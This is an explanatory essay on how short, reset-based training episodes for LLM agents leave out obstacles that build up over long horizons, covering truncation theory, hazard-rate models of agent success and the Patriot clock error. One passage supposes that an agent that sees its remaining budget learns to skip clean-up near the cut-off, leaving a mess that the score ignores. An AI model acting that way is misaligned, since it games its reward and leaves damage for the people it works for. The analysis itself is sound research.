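# Episode Length Limits in Agent Training and Obstacles That Appear Only Over Long Horizons

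## Episodes, resets and the obstacles that need time to form

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools such as a command line or a web browser, receiving the result, and acting again. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tools, stores notes and retries failures. Developers train agents in part by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that led to good scores. Each attempt is an episode. Most episodes start from a clean copy of a small computer environment and end within minutes or hours, but the work people now give agents can last for days or weeks. Some obstacles in long work take time to form. For example, mistakes accumulate in files, facts go out of date, money runs out, or a supplier raises a price. It is an open question whether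 agents meet such obstacles in training, and whether agents that don't can handle them later.

### How an episode works

In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe how training environments work, based on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training material for them. A task consists of a prompt and a grader. An environment supplies the actions the model can take and the surroundings in which they take effect. For example, it might be a code repository, frozen at a version that fails some of its tests, on a machine where the model can edit files and run commands. The model tries to fix the bug, the grader runs the tests and assigns a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Other environments imitate a spreadsheet program or a holiday-rental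 site, and a single imitation may host hundreds of tasks.

A rollout is the full record of one attempt, including each action and its result. A single rollout carries little information, because common algorithms (Barber and Denain give GRPO as an example) learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. They favour attempts that succeed over those that fail, so they learn nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

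The same task runs dozens of times, and the runs can be compared fairly only if they all start from the same place, so a reset restores the environment to a fixed start state before each new episode. NVIDIA's software documentation *Environments* similarly explains that a clean state keeps attempts independent and lets the trainer attribute the reward to what the agent did on that task. If attempt 6 fills the disk and attempt 7 inherits it, attempt 7 fails, and the algorithm penalises actions that may have been good. Resets prevent this, typically by giving each episode its own sandbox, an isolated container that the trainer can throw away, but they also mean that no agent has to deal with a disk filled by earlier episodes.

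The textbook formalism has the same feature. In the version that *Leave no Trace* (2017) sets out, an episode starts in a state $s_0$ drawn from a distribution $p_0$. At each step $t$ the policy $\pi$ (here, the model) picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected total reward

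$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. After step $T$ the trainer draws a fresh $s_0$, and the old final state vanishes. Whatever mess the agent has left at step $T$ costs it nothing, unless the grader looks for it. An episode can also end before the agent has finished, because it reached a limit on time, turns or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). This is truncation.

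Researchers in robotics worried about resets long before language models had tools, because someone has to put the robot's block back on the table. *Leave no Trace* tried to avoid that labour by training a second policy only to undo what the first had done. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objected more broadly that benchmarks assume a reset on demand, whereas real learning takes place in a world that never resets. The labour argument mostly doesn't apply to software agents, since starting a new container takes little work, but the broader objection does.

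### What "long" measures

People measure the length of a task in at least five units: steps (actions by the agent), tokens, machine time (how long the computers are busy), elapsed time (from start to finish, including waiting) and human working time (how long a person would need). A task is often long by one measure and short by another. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026), a talk by a co-founder of the company Theta Software, gives the example of a financial analyst who wants new colours throughout a large Excel workbook. By hand this could take days. An agent can write some twenty lines of Python that visit every cell and replace one fill colour with another, and the script runs in seconds. The task is days long in human working time but very short in steps, tokens and machine time. Completing it shows that the agent can find the right script, but not whether it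 could keep a piece of work in order for days.

The most widely circulated figures are in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives software tasks to human experts, times them, and fits a curve to an agent's success rate against those times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human duration at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR (2026), in a note by one of the measure's main authors, describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at that success rate. This is different from the time an agent can run unattended, because agents are typically several times faster than the experts on the tasks they complete. The labour has to be serial, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the answer to one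 has no bearing on the next. Garg similarly argues that joining unrelated tasks together in a training environment lengthens the run without making an early mistake matter later.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes the opposite of the workbook, an agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When a part falls below its safety stock (the reserve against late deliveries and sudden demand), the agent invites quotes from suppliers, chooses one, submits the price to the procurement manager for approval, then orders the parts and tracks the delivery. The manager takes two days to respond, and the goods take three weeks to arrive. Meanwhile the supplier may raise the price after the order is placed, ask a question, or fail to answer at all. The agent acts in short bursts between long waits, so the task lasts more than three weeks but uses little machine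 time. This seems to be common for agents in business use. Cloudflare, which has an interest in the point because it sells hosting for such agents, lists waits of hours to days for human approval and of minutes to months for scheduled wake-ups.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that the literature tends to conflate. Long horizon is a property of a task that takes many sequential decisions. Long context is a property of a model that can attend to many tokens at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information available now will still be available at some later step or session. Any of them can occur without the others. A harness can carry a model with a short context through a very long task by compaction, which replaces the history with a summary and may lose an important detail. A model with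 an enormous context has no long-term memory if each session starts blank. A shopping assistant that stores a customer's shoe size has long-term memory even if none of its tasks is long. The survey measures horizon in steps, so the stock order might count as a fairly short task even though it would expose the agent to three weeks of other people's decisions.

### Four obstacles

Accumulated state drift is the build-up of small errors and side effects in files, databases or notes until they obstruct the work. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) traces it to ordinary operations. File writes, software installations and temporary folders scatter across a workspace until the model cannot tell which files have changed or which earlier test results still hold. A single unnoticed failure is enough to start drift. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that miss a silent command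 failure, treat the step as done and issue more commands that depend on it. In the stock example, a call to the supplier might time out and the agent might log the order as placed. Every later check of the log would then confirm an order that the supplier never received. Drift needs many steps that depend on earlier ones and state that persists between them, but it does not need much elapsed time, so a fast agent could ruin a workspace in an afternoon.

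*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" differently, to mean that an agent acts on an old or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in its context. The agent fails to use a correct record, whereas in accumulated state drift the record itself is wrong. Such failures are hard to tell apart by reading a transcript. A judge model from a different model family agreed with the paper's labels at only κ = 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counts of "drift" from different papers therefore can't be meaningfully combined.

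A stale assumption was true when the agent formed it and no longer is. Its natural ingredient is time, and *ERRAND* (2026), a paper on how agents should maintain stored knowledge, gives a simple model of how. Take a recorded fact, such as a price band. Let it stop holding at rate $\lambda$ and come back at rate $\mu$, and let $q$ be the probability that the record is wrong. If nobody checks for a time $\Delta$, then

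$$q(t+\Delta) = q^{\infty} + \big(q(t) - q^{\infty}\big)\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q^{\infty} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

The probability that the record is wrong rises from zero, just after a check, towards the long-run value $q^{\infty}$. With invented rates of 0.05 a day in each direction for the supplier's price, it is 0.2% one hour after the quote, 9% after the manager's two days and 45% after 23 days. For an agent that trains only on the first hour, rechecking the price takes extra actions and changes the outcome in about two of every thousand episodes. If the reward gives any weight to speed, training therefore slightly discourages rechecking, which the real job requires.

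A decision based on current facts can be out of date by the time the agent carries it out. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) studies this problem, which can arise when an agent picks the cheapest supplier on Monday but gets approval on Wednesday. It proposes recording what each decision depends on, sending later updates to that decision, and checking it again before acting. The tests used short synthetic streams of news, so they support the mechanism better than any particular error rate. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering practice, where a harness saves the agent's state while a human decides and then wakes the agent in "a slightly different world."

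Resource exhaustion means running out of something the agent consumes gradually, such as disk space, money, a quota of calls to an outside service, or the context window. The context window is the easiest to analyse. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that if the harness shows the model its whole history at every turn, the history grows in proportion to the number of steps times the average output per step, and a larger window or better compaction only postpones the overflow. The model's reasoning gets worse well before then. Other resources run out less visibly. Jianshu She's *AgentRM* (2026) analysed over 40,000 GitHub issues filed against six agent frameworks and found finished processes that never released their slots, rate limits that set off further failures, and memory that grew without bound. Because people file issues when something breaks, these reports show that such faults occur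 but not how often. An agent exhausts a resource only if it consumes enough, through steps or machine time, to reach the limit before the resource is refilled. Resets refill resources between training episodes, so an agent may fill its context window in training but never empty a bank account.

Changing circumstances are changes in the world that the agent did not cause, such as a new price, a revised request or an updated interface. When a price changes, the old price in the agent's notes becomes a stale assumption. The two often occur together, though an agent can also make its own notes stale, for example by renaming a file that they mention. Changing circumstances require other actors, or at least a process that runs independently of the agent. METR's tasks include no multi-turn exchanges with a person, and a code repository frozen at one version has no colleagues working in it. Outside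 changes become more likely as time passes, but a designer can introduce one in the fifth minute of an episode. *STT-Arena* (2026) does this with tool-using tasks whose conditions change midway. In its comparison of successful and failed runs, some models kept retrying a blocked route with nearly the same request, and one mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to repair it.

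Of these obstacles, only stale assumptions and changing circumstances depend on calendar time, and only because other things happen as it passes, which a simulated clock can imitate. A designer could also start an episode with a cluttered workspace or a nearly empty budget. But the agent would then be cleaning up a mess it did not make, with no chance to learn which of its own habits produce one.

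### A clock error at Dhahran

Engineers have long known that a fault may not show up in short runs. In a well-documented case from the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The missile hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributed the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran.

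The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it used a truncated value. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths, so the error grows to about 0.34 seconds. GAO does not give the per-tenth figure, but its table is consistent with it, listing an error of 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

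The same table shows why nobody noticed the error earlier. To follow a missile, the system predicted where it would appear next and looked only inside a window around that point, called the range gate. The clock error shifted this window by 7 metres after one hour of running, 55 metres after eight hours, and 137 metres after about 20 hours, when the target fell outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and its window was off by 687 metres. A one-hour test would have shown about a twentieth of the shift needed to lose the target.

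The designers had intended the Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one location. When Israeli users reported a 20% shift after eight hours, two weeks before the attack, Army officials thought this was atypical because they assumed other users did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They wrote a correction, and on 21 February they warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack. The Army ran an endurance test only afterwards.

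The Patriot failure also resulted from an incomplete software update. Robert Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times carry the same tiny proportional error, it cancels almost completely. When programmers adapted the old code to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine but called it in only some of the places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. The rounding error took about 20 hours to throw the system off its target, so the incomplete update did no visible harm early on. Similar faults can be hard to notice in a program or an agent's workspace that has been through many small modifications.

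Engineers call this general problem software aging. *Software Aging Analysis of Web Server Using Neural Networks* (2012) attributes it mostly to small leftovers such as leaked memory and unreleased file locks, which testers rarely catch because a short test produces few visible errors. The standard cure is to restart the system before the problem gets too bad. A restart would have worked at Dhahran, where rebooting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

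Resetting an agent solves only part of the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that restoring an agent's local state doesn't undo what it has already committed to outside services, and that agent frameworks often keep no record of those effects. If the stock agent restarts from a clean copy in the second week, its purchase order still stands with the supplier. The agent may well find the part below its safety stock and order it again.

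## What theory predicts when training episodes are cut short

If an agent orders the same part twice, the loss shows up weeks later, when the second delivery arrives. A training episode would have ended long before then, so the mistake would not have lowered the agent's reward. Reinforcement learning researchers studied this kind of problem well before anyone trained language models to use tools, and their results support fairly specific predictions about what an agent will fail to learn when its episodes stop early.

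### Endings and cut-offs

An episode can stop because the task is over or because the trainer has stopped the clock, and a learning algorithm should treat these cases differently. Many algorithms learn a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the total reward the agent can still expect from state $s$. After each step they move the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target. If the agent received reward $r$ and landed in state $s'$, the target is

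$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task ended at } s' \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if the task could have continued.} \end{cases}$$

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that when the real task has no time limit, a step that reaches the training limit should get the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. The term $\gamma V(s')$ estimates the rewards that would have come later, and using it this way is called bootstrapping. Programmers commonly use only $r$, which sets the future value of every state at the cut-off to zero.

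Suppose an agent can give up one point of reward to tidy its workspace just before the cut-off. From a tidy workspace it could go on to earn 10 more points, and from a cluttered one only 2. With $\gamma$ at 1 for simplicity, the bootstrapped target is 9 for tidying and 2 for leaving the mess. The plain target is −1 for tidying and 0 for leaving the mess, so the agent learns to leave it. The optimisation is working correctly, because the agent's score stops at time $T$ and the state of the environment afterwards doesn't affect it. Discounting similarly reduces the weight of later outcomes with every step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its size.

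Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to travel as far as it could in 300 steps, and gave it the remaining time as an input. The robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the very end, which would have left it on the floor if the simulation had continued. A language-model agent that can see its remaining turns or tokens might learn something similar, such as skipping clean-up when its budget is nearly gone.

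The correction works well on such robots. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps. In another of the group's tasks, a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about enough to reach one target, and the corrected agent did far better than the standard one in 1,000-step tests. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that the same change significantly improved results on other simulated bodies, especially those that often survive until the time limit.

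So short episodes do not always produce short-sighted agents. But hopping is an easy case, because the states at step 900,000 resemble those in the first 200. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that an agent with limited time may never explore the whole state space from a fixed starting point. If every episode starts with a clean workspace and stops after two hours, the training data never show what follows from a two-hour-old workspace, so nothing corrects the algorithm's estimate of $V$ there. Pardo and colleagues propose randomising the start states, so that some episodes begin where others left off.

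Language-model training often has no value function to correct, because algorithms such as GRPO compare only the scores of complete attempts. Deducting points for leftover processes or a misleading log entry can serve the same purpose as $V(s')$, but only for the kinds of damage the grader's designer thought of.

### What fits inside an episode

A simple calculation shows how much a short episode leaves out. If an event strikes at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it appears in an episode of $H$ hours is

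$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda H}.$$

For an event that happens once a month, $\lambda$ is 1/720 per hour. A two-hour episode has a 0.28% chance of including one, so about 2,800 episodes in a million do. That may be enough to learn from, although it is a small share of the training.

Obstacles that accumulate are different because short episodes may never reach them. If a disk takes 100 hours of work to fill, no two-hour episode that starts with an empty disk will contain a full one. A million such episodes add up to about 228 years of experience, all of it from the first two hours of work. The agent will encounter a full disk in training only if an episode starts with the disk full or nearly full. Obstacles that require several random events fall in between. Suppose that a budget can absorb two price rises but not three, and that prices rise about once a month. The table compares the three cases.

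| Length of run | Meets a monthly event | Meets three monthly events | Meets a 100-hour build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.28% | 1 in 280 million | never |
| 24 hours | 3.3% | 1 in 170,000 | never |
| 1 week | 21% | 1 in 560 | always |
| 30 days | 63% | 1 in 12 | always |

The last column assumes that the agent works without pause, so elapsed time equals machine time. The other columns assume that the event can occur in the training environment, which may overstate how often agents encounter it. For example, the rate of outside changes in a frozen code repository is zero.

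An episode may also include an event but end before its consequences, as when a price change does its damage three hours later and the episode lasts only two. Rare events also cause a problem when the algorithm compares attempts at the same task. Suppose there are 64 two-hour attempts and the monthly event strikes each one independently. There is a 16% chance that at least one attempt meets the event, but only a 1.4% chance that two or more do. The algorithm will therefore usually compare an affected attempt with attempts that had no such problem. If the affected attempt fails, the update discourages what the agent did, even if it responded sensibly. A designer can avoid this by scheduling the same event in every attempt.

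### Mistakes that compound

Many obstacles follow from the agent's own earlier errors, but the formula for coverage treats them as external events. The classic analysis of such errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. It matters for language models because they are first trained by a form of imitation, predicting the next piece of text that a person wrote.

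Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a copying policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate $\epsilon$, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Let $J$ be the total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

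*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for why loss can grow faster than task length. A learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. The mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, which its training didn't cover, and in the worst case it doesn't recover for the rest of the task. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the learner in this worst case loses an average of about 5 steps in a task of 100 steps and about 370 in a task of 1,000, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times the loss.

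The worst case assumes that the policy never recovers from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that depends on how well an expert could recover. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself then satisfies $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound on the extra cost grows linearly with the task's length, $T$. If a wrong action does permanent damage, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic. The paper's training method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the resulting situations, and adds the answers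 to the training data, so the learner also trains on situations that its own mistakes lead to.

Reinforcement learning does this too, since agents train on states that their own actions produce. The quadratic bound for copying therefore does not apply directly to these agents, at least within the length of their training episodes. Beyond that length, the agent is again in states it never visited in training. How much this hurts performance depends on $u$, which may be large for accumulated state drift, because a wrong log entry that is easy to correct the same day can be hard to trace a week later.

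A simpler model describes failure directly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of fatal error in every minute of the task. He measured time by how long the task takes a person. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, the same thing as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds at a 24-hour task with probability $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, and it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of under two minutes. Ord found that the model fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an additional parameter, but he compared the fits informally and called for a proper statistical test. He took the fit as indirect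 evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If obstacles accumulated, the hazard would no longer be constant, because the chance of failure in the tenth hour would depend on what the agent had left behind in the first nine. Suppose an agent with a 24-hour half-life also picks up an extra hazard of 0.001 per hour for every hour it has worked. Its success rate on two-hour tasks drops from 94.4% to 94.2%, which few evaluations would detect. On 100-hour tasks it drops from 5.6% to 0.04%. Training on two-hour episodes would give almost no signal of the problem.

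The first analyses to look for such a change found the opposite. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, in which

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard rises ($k > 1$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or falls ($k < 1$) during the task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard, because $k$ was below 1 for every model. Typical values were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With the same two-hour horizon, a $k$ of 0.6 gives a success rate of 4.6% at 24 hours, about 190 times the constant-hazard figure, and the human value gives 18%.

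But the hazard across many tasks can appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any of them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half, each with a constant hazard. Average success is 45% at two hours and 36% at four, whereas a constant hazard fitted to the two-hour figure would predict 20% at four. The overall hazard seems to fall only because successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of METR's type cannot rule out a rising hazard, however precisely they are measured.

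Zhao gets around this by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard on each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds at two hours. If the hazard rises, the two shorter runs are more likely to both succeed than the single longer run is to succeed. On METR's public data, none of the estimates showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of METR's two releases, the estimates suggested a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times to reduce the influence of shared technical faults.

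The evidence for a rise in hazard is weaker in the newer release. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the release's ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. The data cannot confirm this because METR never ran the same task at several lengths. Longer tasks might be harder for agents in ways that human working time does not measure. As Ord points out, METR's tasks also have lax resource limits and no other agents, so they provide little evidence about exhausted budgets or changing circumstances, whether their hazard rises or falls.

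### One score for many steps

A longer episode would let the agent meet these obstacles, but it would not necessarily teach the agent to handle them. Most agent training gives one score at the end of an episode. A pass or fail score carries at most one bit of information, or a two-thousandth of a bit per step in a 2,000-step episode. The basic update makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including useless and mildly harmful ones, and relies on many repetitions to average out the errors.

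The number of attempts needed to detect the effect of a single choice grows quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeds about half the time and the better option at one step raises its success rate by 10 percentage points, roughly 200 attempts with each option are enough to distinguish the effect from noise. In a much longer task, the same choice might raise success by only 1 point because so many other things also affect the result, and detecting it would take about 20,000 attempts with each option. Barber and Denain's interviewees worked with groups of 64 or 128 attempts. Although training pools evidence across many tasks, the effect of a small habit such as deleting temporary files could easily be lost in the noise.

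Attempts at long tasks also tend to get identical scores, which gives an algorithm that compares attempts nothing to learn from. Under Ord's original model, an agent with a two-hour half-life averages one success in 128 attempts at a 14-hour task. At a 24-hour task, there is about a 97% chance that all 128 attempts fail. A lower hazard on long tasks would make this problem start at longer task lengths, and a rising hazard would make it start at shorter ones. In either case, an algorithm learns least from comparing final scores on the tasks most likely to contain slow obstacles.

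Chen and colleagues found across the literature they surveyed that final scores become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating feedback on individual steps. One method trains a separate model to score the intermediate work. This gives the learner much more information, but the scorer can have trouble detecting drift, since every step can look reasonable on its own. For example, logging an order as placed looks sensible to a scorer without the information that the call to the supplier timed out. Chen and colleagues also warn that if the step scores used in training and evaluation rest on the same assumptions about progress, they may share the same errors. Evaluation would then also miss any kind of drift that the scorers missed in training.

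### Learning without resets

A more radical remedy is to remove the resets, a setting that *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* defines formally. The algorithm draws $s_0$ only once, and the agent must then continue from whatever state it reaches. For intermediate cases, the paper has the environment reset at each step with probability $\epsilon$ (now a reset rate rather than an error rate) and otherwise respond as usual, so the agent can expect a reset about every $1/\epsilon$ steps. Typical robotics benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the robot runs on its own for a few seconds to a few minutes. The paper suggests that people could reasonably intervene every few hours or days, which is every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

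It also defines two different goals for such training. In the deployment setting, the agent practises without resets and its final performance counts from a fresh start, like a robot that trains in one messy house and then has to clean another. In the continuing setting, the score is the average reward over the agent's whole life:

$$\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

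Averaging reward over an unlimited horizon reverses the incentive that a cut-off creates. If the agent works perfectly for 100 hours, then fills the disk and earns nothing afterwards, its average reward tends to zero. In two-hour episodes, only the good hours would have counted.

In the paper's simulated tasks, standard algorithms did worse as resets became rarer, and even algorithms designed to work without resets often got stuck in one part of the environment. Some situations can't be escaped at all. A robot arm that pushes an object beyond its reach can't fetch it back, so the formalism lets the agent ask for outside help. A software agent can take more irreversible actions than the robot, such as sending emails and placing orders. Resets also allow a fair comparison between attempts. These are good reasons to keep resets, even though resets leave slow obstacles out of training.

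### Whether short practice carries over

Whether this matters in practice depends on how well skills from short episodes transfer to long jobs. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says the AI laboratories are betting that these skills transfer very well. On his account, they expect training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments to produce general skills, including the ability to keep an open-ended job going for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The agent is then supposed to learn whatever else it needs within its context window. New employees often need six months to become productive, so perhaps an agent could learn a job by holding six months of experience in its context, with no change to its weights.

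Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, presents this view fairly. Models need far more examples than people do, but a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. How quickly a model learns within a session is what matters to a user, and Patel agrees that this has been improving. In an interview with him, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared reinforcement learning to the earlier history of pre-training. Laboratories began with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests, then moved on to code and many other kinds of work, and Amodei expects generalization to increase as the range widens. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports that Amodei finds the difference between how models and people learn interesting but probably unimportant.

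Patel objects that an agent can't practise many valuable skills this way. He argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task in identical, replayable environments. Code is grindable, but building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign is not, because the feedback takes months or years and nobody can rerun the same year with one decision changed. As evidence, he points out that agents have been slower to learn to operate ordinary websites than to write code, although it is easy to check whether an online order went through. Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing its checkout, and imitation sites take a lot of work to build. This is suggestive, but Patel also lists other possible causes of the slower progress, such as the shortage of good visual training data and the amount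 of context that video uses up.

Patel also cites his interview with Amodei, in which Amodei explained why models get worse with very long contexts. Amodei said that a laboratory trains a model at one context length and serves it at another, and that if the second is much longer, "maybe you get these degradations." Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks does not necessarily generalize to long ones, but adds, "Maybe I'm reading too much into it."

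Amodei's remark was about the number of tokens in front of the model, so it probably has little bearing on how long a job lasts in calendar time. A job can run for weeks without exceeding the context length used in training, because the harness can compact the history. The stock agent from the previous section runs only to handle short messages, so if it fails in the third week, a long context is unlikely to be the reason. The remark is more relevant to an agent that keeps its full history in view. It also weakens the idea of putting six months of work into a context window, unless laboratories train at close to that length.

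The stronger argument for the laboratories' bet is that many slow obstacles can be handled with ordinary habits. Checking a price before relying on it is the same action whether the price is an hour old or a month old, so an agent could learn it from short episodes in which prices change. Hopper's million steps are a small-scale example of short practice being enough. The bet looks weakest for obstacles whose later states look nothing like the early ones, or whose causes lie hundreds of steps back, because the coverage calculation is unfavorable there and a single final score makes learning harder. Patel calls the question empirical, and experiments that train at one episode length and test at another address it more directly than either side's arguments.

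Patel complains that anything an agent learns on the job disappears with the context unless something returns it to the model's weights. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that lessons can also be kept in the harness, as memories, reusable skills and working rules that persist between sessions. Updating the weights can make a model lose old abilities as it acquires new ones. In one study they review, continued fine-tuning damaged domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Notes in a harness avoid that problem, but they can go out of date or fill up with mistakes. An agent trained only in fresh containers gets little practice at noticing when its notes are wrong.

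## How long training episodes run, and how far measured ability exceeds them

Several research groups have published the limits they set on training episodes. Most of their agents learn to repair software, because a test suite can easily check the result. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a lightweight way to give each attempt its own isolated environment. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) is an open recipe for training agents that work through a command line, and *Maco-RL* (2026) mixes several kinds of task in one training run. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with another way of learning from the agent's own attempts, but collects those attempts in much the same way. The longest episodes are in *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that reproduces the results of machine-learning papers.

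| Recipe | Limit on length | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-MiniSandbox* | 5 minutes | 1 minute per command |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 30 minutes, any number of turns | 2 GB of memory, 2 GB of storage |
| *Maco-RL* (software tasks) | 60 minutes or 150 steps | 96,000 or 128,000 response tokens, depending on the stage |
| *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* | 100 turns | 131,072-token context window, no compaction |
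| Liu and colleagues | 2 hours, rising to 6 in later stages | context window, with longer histories split into pieces |

Which limit ends an episode depends on how the agent works. *Maco-RL* lets the model write up to 8,000 tokens per turn, and an agent that always wrote that much would use up a 128,000-token budget in 16 turns. An agent would have to average under 900 tokens a step to reach step 150. One that writes long explanations may therefore run out of tokens within minutes, while one that writes little may run for the full hour.

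Agents are usually penalized for running out of time. *OpenThoughts-Agent* gives zero reward to any attempt that times out. *Maco-RL* stops some attempts before they time out. It runs eight attempts at each task and, once seven have finished, ends the last one if it has been running for 40 minutes, so that other machines don't have to wait. But attempts that hit trouble probably take longer, so the early stop is likely to end the ones in which the agent had the most to recover from.

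Every attempt also starts afresh. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes software for running training attempts on shared computing clusters. For each task, the software sets up a sandbox, runs the agent in it, and scores the output. Liu and colleagues' system can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once and destroys each one after a single use, so even their six-hour episodes begin with nothing left over from earlier ones.

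This is good evidence about common practice in open research, but weaker evidence about the top-ranked models, because the largest developers may well train on longer episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey similarly under-represents unpublished industrial work.

### What keeps episodes short

The most obvious cost of a long episode is delay. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer starts a batch of attempts, waits for all of them to finish, updates the model and starts the next batch with the improved version. If an episode lasts $L$ minutes and everything else takes $c$ minutes, the number of sequential updates in a day is

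$$N = \frac{1440}{L + c}.$$

In the table, $c$ is zero and the batch size is that of *Maco-RL*, which uses eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 256 attempts, per update.

| Episode length | Updates per day | Time for 500 updates | Scored attempts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 720 | 17 hours | 184,320 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 42 days | 3,072 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 250 days | 512 |

Overhead reduces the number of updates per day most when episodes are short. If scoring and updating take ten minutes, two-minute episodes allow 120 updates a day instead of 720, while the other two rows barely change. Real overheads can be large. *OpenThoughts-Agent* lists about 46 hours at training step 48. If this is the elapsed time of the run, each update took just under an hour, nearly twice the limit on a single attempt.

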